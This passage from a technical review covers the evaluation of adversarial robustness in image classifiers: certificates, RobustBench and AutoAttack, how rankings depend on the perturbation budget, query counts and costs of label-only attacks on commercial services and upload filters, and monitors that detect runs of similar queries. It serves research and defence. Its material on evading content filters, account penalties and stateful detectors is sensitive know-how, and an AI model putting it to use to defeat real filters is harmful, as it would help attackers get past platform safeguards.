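Cullen and colleagues are right that a certificate can be almost irrelevant when its norm differs from the attacker's. Their theorem converts an ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.009, the same figure as above. They add that many current certificates are too small to rule out even imperceptible adversarial changes.

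Cullen and colleagues' other objections are less conclusive. Certificates can help attackers by showing how far they must perturb an input, but an operator can keep them private, as the paper recommends. The paper is also inconsistent, calling the size of the certified region a reliable proxy for the attacker's cost but elsewhere denying that it measures the effort an attack requires. The worry that certificates will make operators complacent is a prediction about people, supported mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, which could become mere advertising if a system's makers are not open about how it works. The sensible response would be to explain the guarantees better.

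Mangal and colleagues are more optimistic about future methods than their evidence strictly supports. They cite a proof that, for well-separated data, some function is accurate, robust and easy to certify with a Lipschitz bound, but they concede that the proof does not show such a function is practical to learn. Several of them also work on the Lipschitz methods they recommend. Those methods do have a practical advantage, because an operator can compute the Lipschitz constant in advance and then check each new input with almost no computation. With smoothing at the 2019 settings, the operator would have to run the model on 100,000 noisy copies of each image to certify it.

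## Benchmark experiments that vary the size of the perturbation

Few large networks have a useful certificate, so researchers compare defences mainly by attacking them. The best-known comparison is RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built it because there were over 3,000 papers on adversarial examples and it was hard to tell which defences improved robustness and which only made the usual attacks fail.

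### How RobustBench ranks defences

Each ranking covers one dataset, one norm and one perturbation budget. For CIFAR-10 the budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and for ImageNet the budget is 4/255 in ℓ∞. Croce and colleagues took these figures from earlier papers, on the assumption that no change of that size alters what a picture shows. They test every model with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run in a fixed order:

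- A gradient search tries to increase the model's cross-entropy loss, which is the quantity that training normally reduces. It adjusts its own step size.
- The same search runs again with a loss based on the gaps between the labels' scores. A model with very large scores can make the cross-entropy loss so flat that a computer rounds its gradient to zero. Multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect on this other loss.
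- A third method looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a particular wrong label.
- Square Attack ignores the gradient and uses only the model's outputs, as a black-box attacker would.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly before the attacks, and the four attacks then cause it to misclassify 30, 5, 1 and 0 of the remaining images. Its robust accuracy is 54%. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so every model gets the same test.

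In April 2026, RobustBench's ranking for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 contained 98 defended models. The top model labels 93.68% of images correctly when they are unaltered and 73.71% under attack. An ordinary network, included for comparison, labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack. A well-known adversarially trained model from 2018 scores 44.04% under attack, and the leader in early 2021 scored 66.56%. The newest entries date from 2024, so either progress has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting models. Even an ideal model might score below 100%, since people misread some images altered within this limit.

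### Why an attack can make a model look too robust

Researchers have often overestimated robustness because their attacks missed adversarial examples. By 2018, Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had shown in three papers that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their designers had reported.

A common cause is a gradient that doesn't indicate how to change the image. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the image. Most tiny changes disappear in the rounding, so the gradient is zero. A change that pushes some pixels to the next level may still make the model misclassify the image, but an attack that relies on the gradient won't find it.

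A common sign of such failures is that a stronger attacker appears to do worse than a weaker one. If black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones, the white-box attack must be missing adversarial examples that exist. A targeted attack that succeeds more often than an untargeted one is equally suspicious, because any success for the targeted attack would also count as a success for the untargeted one.

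Croce and colleagues saw this sign in a network that keeps only the most active units in each layer. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered it to 18.5%, and more than ten percentage points of that drop came from Square Attack, which ran after the white-box attacks. Running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one lowered the accuracy to 7.4%. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers a score by more than 0.2 points.

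RobustBench also excludes models whose gradient is generally zero, models whose answers are partly random, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. These models tend to defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. Croce and colleagues concede that excluding them may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable scores to a complete list.

These precautions are not always enough. RobustBench records four cases in which researchers added a component to an existing robust model and the extended model scored higher under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack then removed the gain. Three involve MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. The fourth involves a neural ODE block, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation. One of the MeanSparse models is on RobustBench's list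 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes.

| Component and base model | Base model alone | With component, AutoAttack | With component, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
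| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Every extended model ends up scoring slightly below its base model. Two of the differences are under one point, so the safest conclusion is that the component added no robustness in those cases. The stronger attack on MeanSparse used AutoAttack's two gradient searches with a substitute gradient for the added operator. AutoAttack's warning had not flagged any of the MeanSparse scores as doubtful. The stronger attack on the neural ODE model was a transfer attack prepared on the base model. It did better than attacks with direct access to the full model, which is the same warning sign as before.

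RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy recorded for each, so MeanSparse is second for CIFAR-10. However, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of 186 models from RobustBench, names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model in ℓ∞ and gives its old accuracy of 75.28%.

The CIFAR-10 ranking lists a certified accuracy for only one model, which ranks 92nd. Its designers proved that it is robust on 32.24% of the images, and it classified 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. It classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For the models ranked above it, the published score is only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

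### Why the ranking depends on the budget

Even if attacks were perfect, evaluators would still have to choose a perturbation budget. Suppose model A has minimum adversarial distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 on five inputs, and model B has 0.5, 0.55, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7 on the same inputs.

| Perturbation budget | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
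| 0.4 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 0% |

B would rank first on a leaderboard that used a perturbation size of 0.4, but A would rank first at 0.8. A also has the larger median distance (0.9 against 0.6) and the larger average (0.66 against 0.60). But if the system will never face a perturbation above 0.4, B is the better choice, because A fails on two of the five inputs and B fails on none.

The robustness curves of real models also cross, and the simplest case is a defended model compared with an ordinary one. At a budget of zero, the curve shows accuracy on unaltered images, which is usually higher for ordinary models. Bunzel compared defended models with ordinary ones of the same architecture or, in about half the cases, a related one, so individual gaps are approximate. On CIFAR-10, the models defended against ℓ∞ attacks were 7.6 points less accurate on average. Of 184 such comparisons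 on three datasets, only two favoured the defended model, each by less than half a point. An ordinary model's curve therefore starts higher, but it drops below the defended model's well before 8/255.

Defended models also cross one another. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested small CIFAR-10 networks from five training methods at three budgets in ℓ∞. The robust accuracies were:

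| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Adversarial training with wider margins in one norm | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wider margins in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best method at 1/255, third at 4/255 and the worst of the four defences at 8/255, though by only one point. Papers on CIFAR-10 commonly use budgets in this range, so each ranking would have looked legitimate on its own. The networks had only two convolutional layers and were much weaker than the leaders on RobustBench. The figures also come from a single attack, and a stronger one might change them.

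Risse and colleagues also examined 22 papers on robustness from three major machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for only one perturbation budget, five gave results for a few, and five covered a wide range. Three of the last five were about randomised smoothing, which produces a radius for every input anyway.

In principle, two classifiers can swap places in a robustness ranking any number of times as the perturbation budget grows. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other is more robust at every budget on the second. In their construction, as the budget grows, one classifier fails on a single input, then the other fails on two, then the first fails on two more, and so on. The running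 error counts are 1–0, 1–2, 3–2, 3–4, so the more robust classifier changes at every step.

A single budget can also distort training. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, Risse and colleagues found that the robustness curves of two models changed slope at about 0.1, the budget used to train them. The researchers suspect that training had moved the decision boundary just past the tested distance. A model could score well that way without becoming much more robust in general.

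The budget also has to suit the data. If two images of different classes are a distance D apart, some image lies within D/2 of both. Any label the classifier gives that image is wrong for at least one of the two, so no classifier can be robust on both at a budget of D/2. In samples of 10,000 images from each dataset, Risse and colleagues found that the smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. A larger sample could contain closer pairs. Full robustness on these samples is therefore impossible from a budget of 0.44 for MNIST, about 34/255 for CIFAR-10 and about 9/255 for the traffic signs. The customary MNIST budget of 0.3 would be far too large for the traffic signs.

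### Measuring the whole curve

An evaluator can draw a robustness curve by repeating a fixed-budget attack at many perturbation budgets. Dong and colleagues did this with 20 steps for each white-box attack. A minimum-norm attack is more direct because it searches for the smallest successful perturbation of each image, and the sizes found in a single run are enough to draw the whole curve.

The result depends on how good the attack is, and for a long time attacks were hard to compare. Each new attack beat earlier ones in its inventors' tests, but those tests used different settings and numbers of model passes. *AttackBench* (2024) compares attacks under the same limit on model passes. It also found software faults that kept many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all.

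*AttackBench* measures an attack against the best results of a whole pool. For each image, it takes the shortest perturbation that any attack in the pool found. The resulting curve is the attack frontier, the lowest robustness curve that the pool can produce. An attack's optimality is

$$\mathrm{AOI}(a)=\frac{\mathrm{RA}(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-A_a}{\mathrm{RA}(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-A_*}$$

RA(0) is the accuracy on unaltered images, ε_min is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, A_a is the area under attack a's curve up to ε_min, and A_* is the area under the frontier. Suppose the pool's best distances for model B are the five given above, which average 0.60 and have a maximum of 0.70. If one attack finds distances of 0.5, 0.55, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, its average is 0.61, and its optimality is (0.70 − 0.61)/(0.70 − 0.60) = 90%.

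*Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) combines attacks instead of choosing one. It tests 30 defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, under the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, with 1,000 images per test. The attacks come from a pool of seven minimum-norm methods, some of which also run from several random starting points or target particular wrong labels. A simple procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly makes the addition that most improves optimality per extra model pass, stopping at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. The study calls these passes queries, although it attacks no black-box models.

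The researchers chose the combinations on 17 of the defences and tested them on the other 13. The table gives the number of those 13 defences on which the 12,000-pass combination did at least as well as AutoAttack:

| Norm | Over the whole curve | At the standard budget |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 |

The combination's advantage over AutoAttack is clearest in ℓ2. At a budget of 3, one ImageNet model had a robust accuracy of 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. In ℓ∞ at the standard budget, AutoAttack was better by 0.2 points on average and used at most 6,691 passes per image, while the combination used 12,000. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it has fooled the model, so it needs fewer passes on weak models than on strong ones.

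The close agreement in ℓ∞ supports RobustBench's main ranking, since a largely different set of attacks produced almost the same scores. The check is not fully independent, because one of the new methods adapts AutoAttack's gradient search. The comparison of whole curves is also somewhat uncertain, because AutoAttack does not produce a curve. The researchers ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines.

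Extra passes can only shorten the distances, so a model's estimated curve can only fall. An evaluator can therefore reject a new defence without running the remaining passes if its curve after 4,000 passes already lies below that of an established defence that has had its full 12,000.

### A ranking without a chosen budget

*Adversarial Frontiers* then varied the perturbation budget and ranked the defences by AutoAttack at each setting. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places, and in ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. But in ℓ∞ the researchers observed just one pair of defences whose order changed only above the standard budget. The large shifts are therefore a stronger objection to ℓ2 rankings than to a ranking at 8/255 in ℓ∞.

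To avoid choosing a budget, the study introduces the Defense Optimality Index. It starts from an imaginary model that, on each image, is as robust as the best real model in the pool. The curve of this imaginary model is the defence frontier. The index of a real model f is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier:

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\displaystyle\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{def}}}\mathrm{RA}_f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\displaystyle\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{def}}}\mathrm{RA}_{\mathrm{def}}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}$$

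Here ε_def is the budget at which the defence frontier reaches zero. On the five inputs, the larger of model A's and model B's distances is 0.5, 0.55, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, which averages 0.81. A scores 0.66/0.81 = 81%, and B scores 0.60/0.81 = 74%.

The area under a robustness curve is the average minimum distance, so the index ranks defences in the same order as that average. The index puts A ahead of B even though A fails on two inputs at a budget of 0.2. It gives equal weight to every budget up to ε_def, including budgets that may be far too small or too large to matter in a given use. The researchers advise users to look at the part of the curve where robustness matters to them.

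On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, the same five models lead both the index and the standard ranking, in a slightly different order. The model with the highest index, 87.7%, ranks third at 8/255.

The index still depends on the norm, the attacks and the pool of models. If the attacks miss the closest adversarial example, the measured distance is too long, which can change the order of the models. All the attacks in the pool are white-box and follow the gradient, so a defence that hides its gradient would get too high a score. Adding a model that is very robust on some images raises the frontier and lowers the other models' indices, but does not change their order. In six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm, the order was identical at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes.

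### Robustness in one norm and in another

For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches the robustness curve by a factor that depends on the weights. Risse and colleagues point out that the curves of two linear classifiers can therefore cross in one norm but not in another. Changing the norm can have a larger effect on networks, because it may also change the shape of the curve.

The index from *Adversarial Frontiers* shows how much the norm matters for CIFAR-10 defences. These are the ranks of five of the 20:

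| Norm used in training | Rank in ℓ0 | Rank in ℓ1 | Rank in ℓ2 | Rank in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

Some robustness carries over to other norms, far more than the conversion between norms guarantees. One model trained for ℓ∞ kept about 70% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 77% for the best model in the pool, which was trained for ℓ2. At an ℓ1 budget of 12, the same ℓ∞ model had about 10% accuracy, compared with 52% for the model trained for ℓ1. The ImageNet results are more consistent across norms. Three related models were among the top four in every norm, although all ten ImageNet models were trained only for ℓ∞.

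Croce and Hein compared certificates as well as attacks. One of their MNIST networks had a certified accuracy of 95.6% in ℓ∞ at a budget of 0.1. In ℓ2, at a budget of 0.3, they could not certify any images, but their attacks produced errors on only 2.8%, so the network may well have been robust in ℓ2 too.

On German traffic signs, they found that training for ℓ∞ robustness left a network more vulnerable to ℓ1 attacks than an undefended one. A network with a certified accuracy of at least 63% in ℓ∞ kept an accuracy of at most 12% under ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 3, while an ordinary network kept about 40% under the same attacks.

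Guaranteeing robustness in several norms at once lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 35.4% against any perturbation within 2 in ℓ1, 0.1 in ℓ2 or 2/255 in ℓ∞, while no other network in their comparison exceeded 2%. But it labelled only 53% of unaltered images correctly, against 77% for an ordinary network. A competing network kept 49.2% accuracy under all the attacks they tried, while theirs kept 36.2%. The competing network had no certificate covering the three norms together, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 49.2%, and nobody knows which network is more robust.

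## Experiments that count queries to a hidden model

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, was the first label-only attack that worked on large image networks. It starts from an image that gets a wrong label, which may look very different from the original. It then tries small random steps and keeps those that bring the image closer to the original without losing the wrong label.

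On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, the Boundary Attack found smaller perturbations than one leading white-box attack and slightly larger ones than another. But it sent an average of 1.2 million queries per image before it stopped improving, while the better of the two white-box attacks took 44 model passes.

### How query counts fell

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, put the Boundary Attack's requirement at over 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably. They estimate that later methods reduced this by a factor of between 10 and 1,000. They also ran several label-only attacks on one ResNet-50 classifier and counted the queries each took to bring the median perturbation down to a set size:

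| Attack | Year | Target distance | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2017 | 10 in ℓ2 | 4,555 |
| OPT | 2018 | 10 in ℓ2 | 9,731 |
| Sign-OPT | 2019 | 10 in ℓ2 | 2,873 |
| HopSkipJump | 2020 | 10 in ℓ2 | 1,752 |
| HopSkipJump | 2020 | 8/255 in ℓ∞ | 3,591 |
| RayS | 2020 | 8/255 in ℓ∞ | 328 |

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, attribute the Boundary Attack's inefficiency to its random sampling, which ignores most of the information in the model's earlier answers. Later methods use those answers to estimate a promising direction, and a rough estimate is enough. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which an attack fooled networks on more than 70% of images with correct signs for only the largest 20–30% of the gradient's entries. This helps explain why an attack can succeed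 with a few hundred queries, although measuring the whole gradient entry by entry would take 150,529 queries.

Query counts are still falling. Xu and colleagues' method needed fewer queries than 13 earlier ones, and Liu and colleagues designed theirs for attackers limited to fewer than 100. Attacks have also become easier to program, which a query count doesn't measure. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes a query-efficient method for attacking systems that return scores, which takes fewer than 20 lines of code.

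Every attack in the table ran against the same classifier, so the difference between 9,731 and 1,752 queries comes entirely from the attacks and doesn't mean that the networks became easier to fool. For a fixed model and target, new attacks can lower the lowest known count but cannot raise it.

*SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), found evidence that some query counts were well above the minimum. The review compared targeted attacks on a system that returns only its top label and that label's score. An attack that ignored the score mostly did better than two that used it, including the 2018 method of Ilyas and colleagues. Extra information can't make the best possible attack worse, because the attacker can ignore it, so the two methods that used the score must have used more queries than necessary. The review found only one earlier attack designed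 for systems that return scores for just the top few labels, although most commercial services work this way.

### The distance and success rate behind a count

This report has now given three very different query counts for the Boundary Attack: 1.2 million, over 100,000, and 4,555. They differ mainly because each refers to a different distance. When the attack stopped improving on ResNet-50, its median perturbation had a squared ℓ2 length of 10⁻⁷ per entry, which is an ℓ2 length of about 0.12 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Debenedetti and colleagues stopped counting at an ℓ2 length of 10, about 80 times as long.

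A perturbation of length 10, spread evenly over such a photograph, changes each value by about 6.6 of the 255 brightness steps. One of length 0.12 changes each value by 0.08 of a step, and saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would round most of that away. Many of the 1.2 million queries therefore refined the perturbation more finely than an attacker who has to submit ordinary image files could use. Brendel and colleagues noted that far fewer queries are enough for a nearly imperceptible change. In one targeted attack, after about 10,000 queries, people could see only a cat in a picture that the network still labelled as a Dalmatian.

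A complete report of an attack is therefore a curve. Let D(q) be the median distance over the test images after q queries. The count for a target distance r is

$$Q(r)=\min\{\,q : D(q)\le r\,\}$$

Two attacks' curves can cross, as robustness curves do. RayS reached a perturbation size of 8/255 with less than a tenth of HopSkipJump's queries, but it fails to find very small perturbations, so HopSkipJump finds smaller ones when both have enough queries. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that this matters to a practical attacker, since the perturbations RayS finds are probably small enough.

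A median also doesn't show how many queries the harder images need. When the median distance reaches 10, up to half of the test images may still have larger perturbations, and an attacker who needs one particular image to pass may have to send many more queries. Very easy images can also lower the count. In one of Suya and colleagues' tests, an attack that began by adding random noise succeeded on about 35% of images with its first query, before it had received any output from the model. A fair comparison of two attacks should include their success rates as well as their query counts, because an attack that fails on difficult images can still have a low median.

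### Attacks on commercial services

Ilyas and colleagues tested their method on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels photographs. They wanted it to label a picture of skiers as "dog". The service published no list of its labels, returned a different number of them for different pictures, and gave scores that did not behave like probabilities. The attack started from a photograph of a dog and produced a picture that looked like the skiers but whose top label was "dog", with a score of 91%. The service still recognised the snow, with a score of 84%.

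The attack used a perturbation budget of 0.1 in ℓ∞, twice the limit in the laboratory tests, and the paper gives no query count for it. The experiment shows that a targeted attack on a large commercial service was possible in 2018, but one image without a query count isn't enough to estimate how many queries such attacks need.

Brendel and colleagues attacked two of Clarifai's commercial models, which recognise brands and celebrities, using only the names that the models returned. For a few pictures they found perturbations as small as those on ImageNet networks, but most were 100 to 300 times as large, and some left slightly visible noise.

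Commercial systems may be harder to attack partly because they accept only ordinary image files, while many laboratory attacks rely on adjustments much finer than 1/255. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that this is why a commercial detector of indecent images was much harder to evade than their laboratory models. RayS needed a median of 225 queries to reach a distance of 32/255 on that detector, whereas on ImageNet it had reached 8/255 with 328 queries. The team tested 200 images, while earlier studies of commercial systems had usually tried only three to five because of the fees.

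### When some queries cost more than others

A platform that filters uploads may let a user post thousands of harmless pictures but suspend the account after a few forbidden ones. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose measuring an attack by its cost:

$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

Here c₀ is the base cost of any query, such as a fee, and c_flagged is the extra penalty for a flagged query. Flagging depends on the filter's output, even when that output is wrong. A picture of a puppy is flagged if the filter misclassifies it as indecent, while a successful adversarial example is not flagged.

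To estimate flagged queries on ImageNet, where nothing is forbidden, the researchers treated each picture's original label as the one that the filter blocks. In the ℓ2 test, 3,843 of the Boundary Attack's 4,555 queries were flagged (84%), compared with 4,975 of OPT's 9,731 (51%). The Boundary Attack thus makes 47% as many total queries as OPT but 77% as many flagged ones. With the base cost set to 1, the formula gives:

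| Penalty for a flagged query | Cost of Boundary Attack | Cost of OPT | Boundary Attack as a share of OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,555 | 9,731 | 47% |
| 1 | 8,398 | 14,706 | 57% |
| 10 | 42,985 | 59,481 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 3,847,555 | 4,984,731 | 77% |

The Boundary Attack stays cheaper throughout, but more than half of its advantage disappears as the penalty grows.

Attackers can also reduce their flagged queries by making more unflagged ones, which can reverse a ranking. On the commercial detector, RayS made 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while a modified version made 311, with 79 flagged. The original ranks better by total queries, but the modified version costs less if the added penalty for a flagged query exceeds about 0.92 times the base cost of a query. The detector charged the same for every query, so the penalty would have to come from a platform that used it. Facebook's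 rules at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations. Debenedetti and colleagues counted one account for every seven flagged queries and calculated that the original attack would use up 25 accounts and the modified one 12.

The trade is much worse for attacks that minimise ℓ2 distance. A modified version of HopSkipJump made about a third fewer flagged queries on ImageNet but about 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. Under the cost formula, the change lowers the total cost only if the penalty is more than about 3,300 times the base cost. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter that the real penalty is between 1,000 and 10,000 times the base cost, a range that includes the break-even point. They conclude that such attacks may not be worth their cost against a real filter.

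Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that counting only flagged queries can be as misleading as counting only the total. They consider an attack on X (formerly Twitter) that makes 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts. But X also limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, so an attacker who opens a new account whenever one reaches that limit would need about 400 accounts for the unflagged queries. With only 10 accounts, the attack would take about six weeks.

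Salmani and colleagues designed attacks for any ratio between the two costs and reduced the total cost by up to 40% in some settings. The best attack depends on the platform's rules, which outsiders rarely know exactly. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report total and flagged queries separately, so that readers can apply their own costs.

### Time spent on the attacker's own computer

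Some attacks use fewer queries by computing for longer between them. Suppose one attack needs 200 queries and computes for 10 seconds before each one, while another needs 2,000 and computes for 0.01 seconds before each. If the service answers each query in 0.1 seconds, the first attack takes about 34 minutes and the second about 4. But if the service allows only 100 queries a day, the first takes 2 days and the second 20.

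Suya and colleagues found such a reversal in practice when they compared RayS with BayesOpt, a label-only attack that uses a statistical model of the answers so far to choose each query. Against an ImageNet network, BayesOpt had the higher success rate at every query count up to its limit of 1,000. When they compared the attacks by local running time instead, RayS had a significantly higher success rate. BayesOpt's statistical model grows with every answer, so the attack becomes slow and uses a lot of memory after many queries.

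The reversal doesn't happen for every pair of attacks. When the network returned all its scores, Square Attack, which chooses its changes by random search, beat the corresponding version of BayesOpt on both measures. Running time is harder to compare between studies than query count, because it depends on the computer and the quality of the code. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting it alongside the query count.

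Query counts also miss the computation in transfer attacks, which run almost entirely on substitute models. Researchers usually compare these attacks after a fixed number of local steps, conventionally 40 for targeted attacks. In Suya and colleagues' tests, one transfer attack succeeded on under 20% of images after 40 steps but on nearly 80% when it ran for longer. It did slightly worse than another attack given the same number of steps but better given the same time, because each of its steps took about half as long. The query count was zero for both attacks, so it showed none of these differences.

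### Attacks that need almost no queries

A query count does not measure resistance to transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares an image on a similar model. A system that withstands a million queries from one attacker may still fail on the first image a transfer attacker submits. However, transfer attacks succeed less reliably than query-based attacks. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier targeted attack on Clarifai that sent no queries while preparing its images, and only 18% of those images fooled the service. Their own query-based attacks, run against a laboratory network instead of Clarifai, succeeded on 94% to 99% of images when the network returned scores.

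An 18% success rate may be enough for an attacker who has many suitable images. If each image had an independent 18% chance, the attacker would need between five and six submissions on average to get one success. An attacker who needs one particular image to pass can't rely on an 18% chance. Each failure may also carry a penalty, because a filter flags the images that don't fool it. Transfer attacks are therefore perfectly stealthy only during preparation, although they are usually described that way without qualification.

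Substitute models can also reduce the number of queries in other attacks. Suya and colleagues gave three attacks the same four substitute models and full access to the target's scores:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, which made no use of the substitutes | 100% | 2,317 |
| A published attack that used them to guide its queries | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack, only on images where a transfer attack had failed | 100% | 117 |

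The average of 117 could come from two very different groups of images, such as 95% that needed one query and 5% that needed 2,317 each. The result also depends on good substitutes. Suya and colleagues note that attacks often become much less successful when the substitute's training data has little in common with the target's.

An attacker without a good substitute model can train one on the target's outputs, but this also takes queries. One method of copying a model needs at least 4 million queries for a CIFAR-10 network. This averages 400 queries per image if the attacker then attacks 10,000 images, but 4 million if the attacker attacks only one. Anyone who reports that a transfer attack used no queries should therefore explain where the substitute came from.

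### Monitoring runs of similar queries

Query-based attacks usually submit many slightly different versions of one image, which few ordinary users do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting attacks by looking for this pattern. The system stores a compact description of each query and treats a new query as part of an attack if it is too similar to earlier ones. The detector easily recognised the leading attacks of the time, but the paper also introduced a general strategy for defeating such detectors.

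Unlike this monitoring, the penalties in Debenedetti and colleagues' formula depend only on each query's own label. A picture that the filter labels harmless can still expose an attacker if it closely resembles the previous hundred. Suppose a monitor closes an account at the 50th similar query. An attack with 328 similar queries then needs seven accounts, while one with 2,000 dissimilar queries needs only one. If the monitor compares queries across all accounts, opening new ones no longer helps the first attacker.

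*Blacklight* (2020) points out that the first detector's designers had implemented it only for small datasets such as CIFAR-10, and that it cleared its memory after every detection. It therefore caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries, and a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue. The paper's proposed replacement, also called Blacklight, reduced the success of leading black-box attacks to as little as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). The attacks needed no more queries than before, but they could no longer complete those queries without being detected.

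Blacklight detected none of the attacks that Liu and colleagues later ran against it in their 2026 experiments. A monitor's detection rate has the same weakness as a query count, because both depend on which attacks researchers have tried.

Monitors also mistake honest users for attackers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of a security camera, whose successive pictures are almost identical. A stricter similarity threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest users of this kind. The paper describes another approach, which is to look for accounts that send many queries close to a decision boundary, where the two most likely labels have almost equal probability. Label-only attacks use many of their queries there, so this could catch an attacker whose pictures do not resemble one another.

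### When a count measures the attacker's cost

Query count is a sound measure of cost when every query costs the same and the attacker's other costs are small. This is clearest when a service charges a fixed fee per query. At Clarifai's price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, ignoring the free allowance, HopSkipJump's 1,752 queries would cost about $4 and OPT's 9,731 about $23. Under a strict rate limit, query count similarly determines how long an attack takes. At 1,000 queries a day, HopSkipJump would take 2 days and OPT 10.

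Query count is a poor measure of an attack's difficulty when the attacker has the model on their own hardware and can query it freely. For instance, a company might ship an encrypted model inside a protected part of a processor, which hides the parameters but doesn't limit queries. The attacker is then limited mainly by running time. On a platform that punishes forbidden uploads, the number of flagged queries usually matters more than the total, unless the attack makes so many unflagged queries that posting limits become the larger obstacle.

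A published query count is more useful to an operator as evidence that a system is exposed than as evidence that it is safe. A known attack that needs 328 queries can finish within a day if the service allows 1,000 queries a day. Lowering the limit to 100 would stretch that attack to four days, but a transfer attack or a newer method may still succeed on the first day.

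## Experiments with human observers

Setting a perturbation budget for images means assuming that people would still give every picture within the budget its original label. However, a perturbation's norm may be large even when people see almost no change, or small even when the picture now shows something else.

Suppose a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels has vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). Shifting the stripes one pixel to the right, with the last column wrapping round to the left edge, turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, but the result looks like the same striped picture. This perturbation has ℓ∞ = 1 and ℓ2 = √1024 = 32, the largest values possible for a picture of this size. Brightening every pixel of a mid-grey picture of the same size by 8/255 gives ℓ∞ ≈ 0.03 and ℓ2 ≈ 1.0. The shift is about 32 times as large as the brightening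 in both norms, although people might well overlook either.

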